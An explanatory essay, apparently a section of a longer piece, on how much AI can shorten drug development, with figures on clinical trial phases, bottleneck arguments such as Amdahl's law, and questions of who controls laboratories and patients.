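A drug project usually starts with a target, often a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists design molecules that act on the target and choose one as the candidate. After safety tests in animals, the company tests the drug in people in three phases. Phase 1 tests for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. A regulator then decides whether to approve it.

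| Stage | Typical length | Share that pass | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 2½ to 4 years | No standard figure | About 13 months at Insilico |
| Tests in animals | Months or more | No standard figure | Little measured change |
| Phase 1 | Several months | 63% | Higher pass rate in a small sample |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | 31% | Possibly a higher pass rate |
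| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | 58% | Too few results to tell |
| US review | 6 to 10 months after acceptance | 85% | Little measured change |

The lengths of the three trial phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and are repeated in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The pass rates come from an industry analysis of 7,455 drug programmes between 2006 and 2015, described in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*. Multiplied together, they give a candidate entering Phase 1 a 9.6 percent chance of approval. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) estimated about 14 percent from data on more than 21,000 compounds. Estimates vary most for Phase 3. The FDA's rule of thumb is that only 25 to 30 percent of drugs pass that phase.

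AI has shortened the first stage. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* puts the company's average at 13 months, and Recursion, an American competitor, told GEN that it had taken one cancer drug from a new target to a candidate in under 18 months. These are the companies' own figures. Even if they are typical, AI saves one to three years of a process that can take up to 15, according to PharmaVoice.

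Rentosertib shows what takes up the rest of the time. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which stiffens the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes its discovery and a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people. The next trial divided 71 patients in China into four groups for 12 weeks. According to the review *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end of the trial than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. With about 18 people in each group, chance could account for some of that difference. AJMC reported that the investigators asked for longer and larger trials.

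The Phase 3 trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks each, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). The trial will last more than three years, although each patient takes the drug for only one. Much of the remaining time is spent finding patients and analysing results. A richer company with more hospitals could probably do both faster, but it would still need at least a year to observe the effects of a year's treatment.

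### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

No drug discovered or designed by AI had received full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda. Takeda (2026) reported that in two Phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 31 percent on an older pill and 12 percent on placebo. It also beat Sotyktu, a newer competitor, in another trial. The FDA is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

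Zasocitinib may not count as an AI drug. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* says the drug's inventors designed it with AI, but AIAIAI.FYI notes that they combined machine learning with physics-based simulations and that the "AI-designed" label is disputed.

Other candidates have failed. According to 360info, Recursion dropped its leading drug, a treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, in May 2025 after longer-term data did not confirm the early signs of benefit. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past Phase 1. Recursion's AI also found a new use for an existing Takeda drug, and the early results are more encouraging. Patients with a condition that covers the bowel in precancerous polyps had a median 43 percent reduction in polyps in three months.

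AI may be improving the odds in early trials. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, but only about 40 percent passed Phase 2, which they considered no better than usual. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more recent Phase 2 figure of 45 percent, compared with 29 percent for the industry. All these samples are small. Insilico's chief scientific officer, who would benefit from saying otherwise, told City News Service that AI drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate in patients.

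If the better figures hold up, with 85 percent of drugs passing Phase 1 and 45 percent passing Phase 2, and everything else stays as in the table, about 19 percent of candidates would reach the market. That is twice as many as before, without any trial getting shorter. AI could therefore help medicine a great deal while barely changing how long a drug project takes.

### What instant thinking would save

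Suppose thinking takes 30 percent of a ten-year project and experiments take the rest. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would save three years, so the project would run about 1.4 times as fast. A more capable AI couldn't shorten the project further unless the experiments changed.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. To finish the ten-year project in one year, the AI would have to do the thinking instantly and also cut seven years of experiments to one. (Chips for experiments may set a similar limit in AI research, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes.)

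*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also cites a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, the observation that people often use extra speed to take on bigger jobs rather than finish the old ones sooner. An AI that could think instantly might start a thousand drug projects at once. Each would still take seven years, but with enough laboratories and patients, all thousand would finish together.

Economists have a more general version of the same idea, in which research is a series of tasks and the weakest one limits the result. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster a laboratory would progress on a fixed budget as its machines improved. If machines account for 20 percent of the laboratory's spending, making them 1 percent better speeds up research by about 0.2 percent. Further improvements have less effect, because the laboratory needs to spend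 less on machines as they get better.

His formula also gives an upper limit on how much more perfect machines could achieve than people doing everything on the same budget. This limit depends on the share of tasks that machines can do and on how far extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Greatest speed-up if tasks can't replace one another | Greatest speed-up with milder bottlenecks (Jones's θ = −1) |
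|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The middle column applies Amdahl's law again, with money in place of time, which makes the figures too generous for a single drug. A laboratory can use its savings to hire twice as many technicians, but that won't make a mouse age any faster.

In both columns most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), by Charles Jones (not the Jones cited earlier) and Tonetti, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Even in its fastest scenario, growth does not explode until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that people do. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that automation will happen much earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine,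 and expects the economy to grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in their fastest scenario.

Weak links still allow very large gains before they limit progress. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that output could rise massively before the remaining human tasks held it back, and the table is consistent with this. Even if research sped up tenfold and then no further, it would still transform medicine.

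### Experiments that better thinking could remove

A better scientist chooses better experiments and sometimes finds a way to do without them, whereas the discussion so far has kept the experiments fixed and only sped up the thinking. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) makes the best-known case that this would matter enormously. The AIs in his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would work as biologists, directing robots or human assistants and inventing new methods, rather than just analysing other people's data.

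Amodei argued that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guessed that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

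The slowest-step calculation gives quite a different result for CRISPR. The first CRISPR treatment was approved in 2023, eleven years after the 2012 paper that turned the bacterial system into an editing tool. If better thinking had removed the 25-year delay before that paper, it would have saved about 70 percent of the time from first observation to treatment, rather than 30. But some of those years were spent sequencing the viruses and bacteria that revealed what CRISPR was for. We also know this was a missed opportunity only because CRISPR turned out to be useful. Bacteria have many other odd features, and it would have taken experiments to find out which ones were useful.

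Amodei doubted that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments take a fixed time and scientists have to repeat them with changes until they work. One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought this too cautious and objected that Amodei seemed to assume AI would stay only a bit smarter than the smartest people for years. Amodei answered in a footnote that AI probably would improve itself, but that extra intelligence would bring diminishing returns.

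A simulation by Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, supports both halves of Amodei's position. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, simulated researchers choosing which ideas to test when only one idea in ten was useful. An ordinary researcher picked the best idea 10 percent of the time and otherwise guessed, while a superintelligent one picked it 90 percent of the time. The superintelligent researcher finished about nine times as fast because it wasted fewer tests. But when each test took 100 times as long, even a researcher that always picked the best idea needed nearly 100 times as long to finish. Luuk chose the 10 and 90 percent figures, which limit the advantage to a factor of nine, so the simulation isn't evidence of how much better a real superintelligence would be.

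Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because most drugs barely work. Small benefits do take more patients to detect. A trial needs about 400 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit of a fifth of a standard deviation. If the drug works twice as well, the trial needs about 100 per group, and if it works four times as well, about 25. Regulators also approve strong drugs faster, and Amodei points out that the COVID vaccines took only nine months.

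Safety testing is harder to speed up in this way. However well a drug works, if it harms one person in a thousand, about 3,000 people have to take it for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. The COVID vaccine trials also had the advantage that many people were catching the disease, so they produced results within months. A trial of an anti-ageing drug could take decades unless scientists find an early sign that reliably predicts the result, which Amodei hopes AI will help them do.

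Redesigned trials could help too. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* considers trials that recruit more patients partway through if the benefit looks smaller than expected. It assumes this might raise the Phase 3 success rate from 63 percent to between 70 and 80 percent.

Some companies want to simulate patients. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, gave Reuters its forecasts for several major trials in July 2026, before the results were known, and five of the first six were right, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. It correctly predicted that a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy would disappoint, but wrongly predicted success for another Novartis drug, which targets a blood fat linked to heart disease. Tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about one time in nine, so this is only modest evidence that its forecasts beat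 chance. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for modelling molecules on computers, said in Shanghai that there are good computer models for proteins but not for patients.

A simulation can be useful without replacing trials. If it helped companies avoid half of the Phase 3 trials that would have failed, the patients and hospitals in those trials could take part in others.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

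Amodei's estimate assumes that a clever enough researcher would find plenty left to discover. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that each researcher produces less and less progress. Sustaining the growth in computer chip density, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites their estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years.

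If research gets harder because the easy ideas have been used up, faster research will use up the remaining ideas sooner. At ten times the old pace, five years would use up 50 years' worth of ideas, and research productivity would fall to about a fourteenth of its starting level (2^(−50/13)). The AI research effort would have to grow fourteenfold in those five years to maintain the pace. Developers might manage that for thinking, since they can add chips and improve their models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same point, but adds that artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data. Growing the number of laboratories fourteenfold in five years would be much harder.

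Part of the decline may come from a problem that AI can remove. As knowledge accumulates, scientists have to study longer and specialise more narrowly before they can contribute, which Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. *From Replacement to Orchestration* (2026) attributes longer training and larger teams to this burden. The burden is much smaller for a model trained on the literature of every field. If it is the main cause of the decline, the fourteenfold figure is too pessimistic.

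The evidence on how AI changes research today is mixed. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. As with AlphaFold, the most productive scientists may have been the most likely to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. Research that used AI covered a nearly 5 percent narrower range of topics, probably because AI works best where there is already a lot of data. AlphaFold instead drew biologists towards neglected proteins, perhaps because it supplied the missing data.

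AI advice has done less for people who lack practical skills. In a randomised trial in 2025, published the next year as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, but only some could also use AI models. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the other group completed the core tasks, which is no real difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, though possibly by chance. Today's models are much better than those in the trial, and professionals would have done better than novices. But Amodei's geniuses would sometimes have to tell people which experiments to run, and the trial suggests that good instructions can't quickly replace practice.

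Claude's best-known biological discovery also depended on other people's laboratory work, if a group in Copenhagen is right. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported the group's claim that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The dispute raises the same worry about unpublished work as the one over Navier–Stokes.

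### Who owns the laboratories and the patients

An AI company that wants to develop drugs has to deal with people it doesn't control. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial alone needs 47 hospitals or clinics. Nimbus Therapeutics designed zasocitinib and sold it to Takeda for $4 billion, and Takeda then tested it in trials with nearly 3,000 patients. Each country has its own regulator, and companies often run trials abroad because they can't find enough patients at home. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* examines this practice. All of these people can ask for a share of the profits or work with a competitor instead.

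Slow experiments also give rivals time to catch up. In the ten-year project, a leader that thinks instantly finishes in seven years and a rival that starts at the same time without the AI finishes in ten, so the lead on that one project can't exceed three years. If the rival gets the same AI six months after the leader, it finishes six months behind.

The leader could do more with its lead by starting many projects at once and patenting the results. A patent typically lasts 20 years from filing, so a company that spent a six-month lead designing drugs for hundreds of targets might keep others from selling the same molecules until the 2040s. Rivals could still design different molecules for the same targets, as Takeda and the makers of Sotyktu did. Patents also require companies to publish how their inventions work, so others could learn the science even if the leader kept the profits.

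Testing all those drugs would be expensive. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on trials in people, according to KSL. The $7 billion or so that Isomorphic Labs raised in 2026 would pay for only about 5 percent of one year's trials. An owner whose AI had already made it very rich could hire far more of the world's laboratories and hospitals than that, but it would have to outbid every other drug company for them, and it could not hire the regulators.

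Automated laboratories are a good test of how much the owner of a superintelligence could do without other people. In 2023 the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, ran for 17 days and reported making 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. The robots had mixed and heated the powders quickly enough, but the software had misidentified the products.

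OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, reported a more convincing result in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots, and over six rounds it designed more than 36,000 reactions for making a protein without living cells. Its designs cut the cost of the protein by 40 percent. These reactions take hours, but if each round had required a three-month experiment in mice, the six rounds would have taken a year and a half, no matter how many robots Ginkgo had.

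OpenAI also used somebody else's laboratory. If companies like Ginkgo rent their robots to anyone, automation helps the followers as much as the leader, and a university with a good open-weight model could run the same kind of search. A leader with enough money could instead build its own laboratories, or buy the best ones and turn other customers away. It would then own the results of millions of experiments, including the failures, which scientists rarely publish. Unlike AlphaFold's rivals, who had a public archive, the leader's competitors would have to run the experiments again or steal the data.

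Trials in patients are harder to keep secret. Companies generally have to register them publicly before starting, so competitors can see which diseases and drugs a leader is working on years before it has anything to sell.
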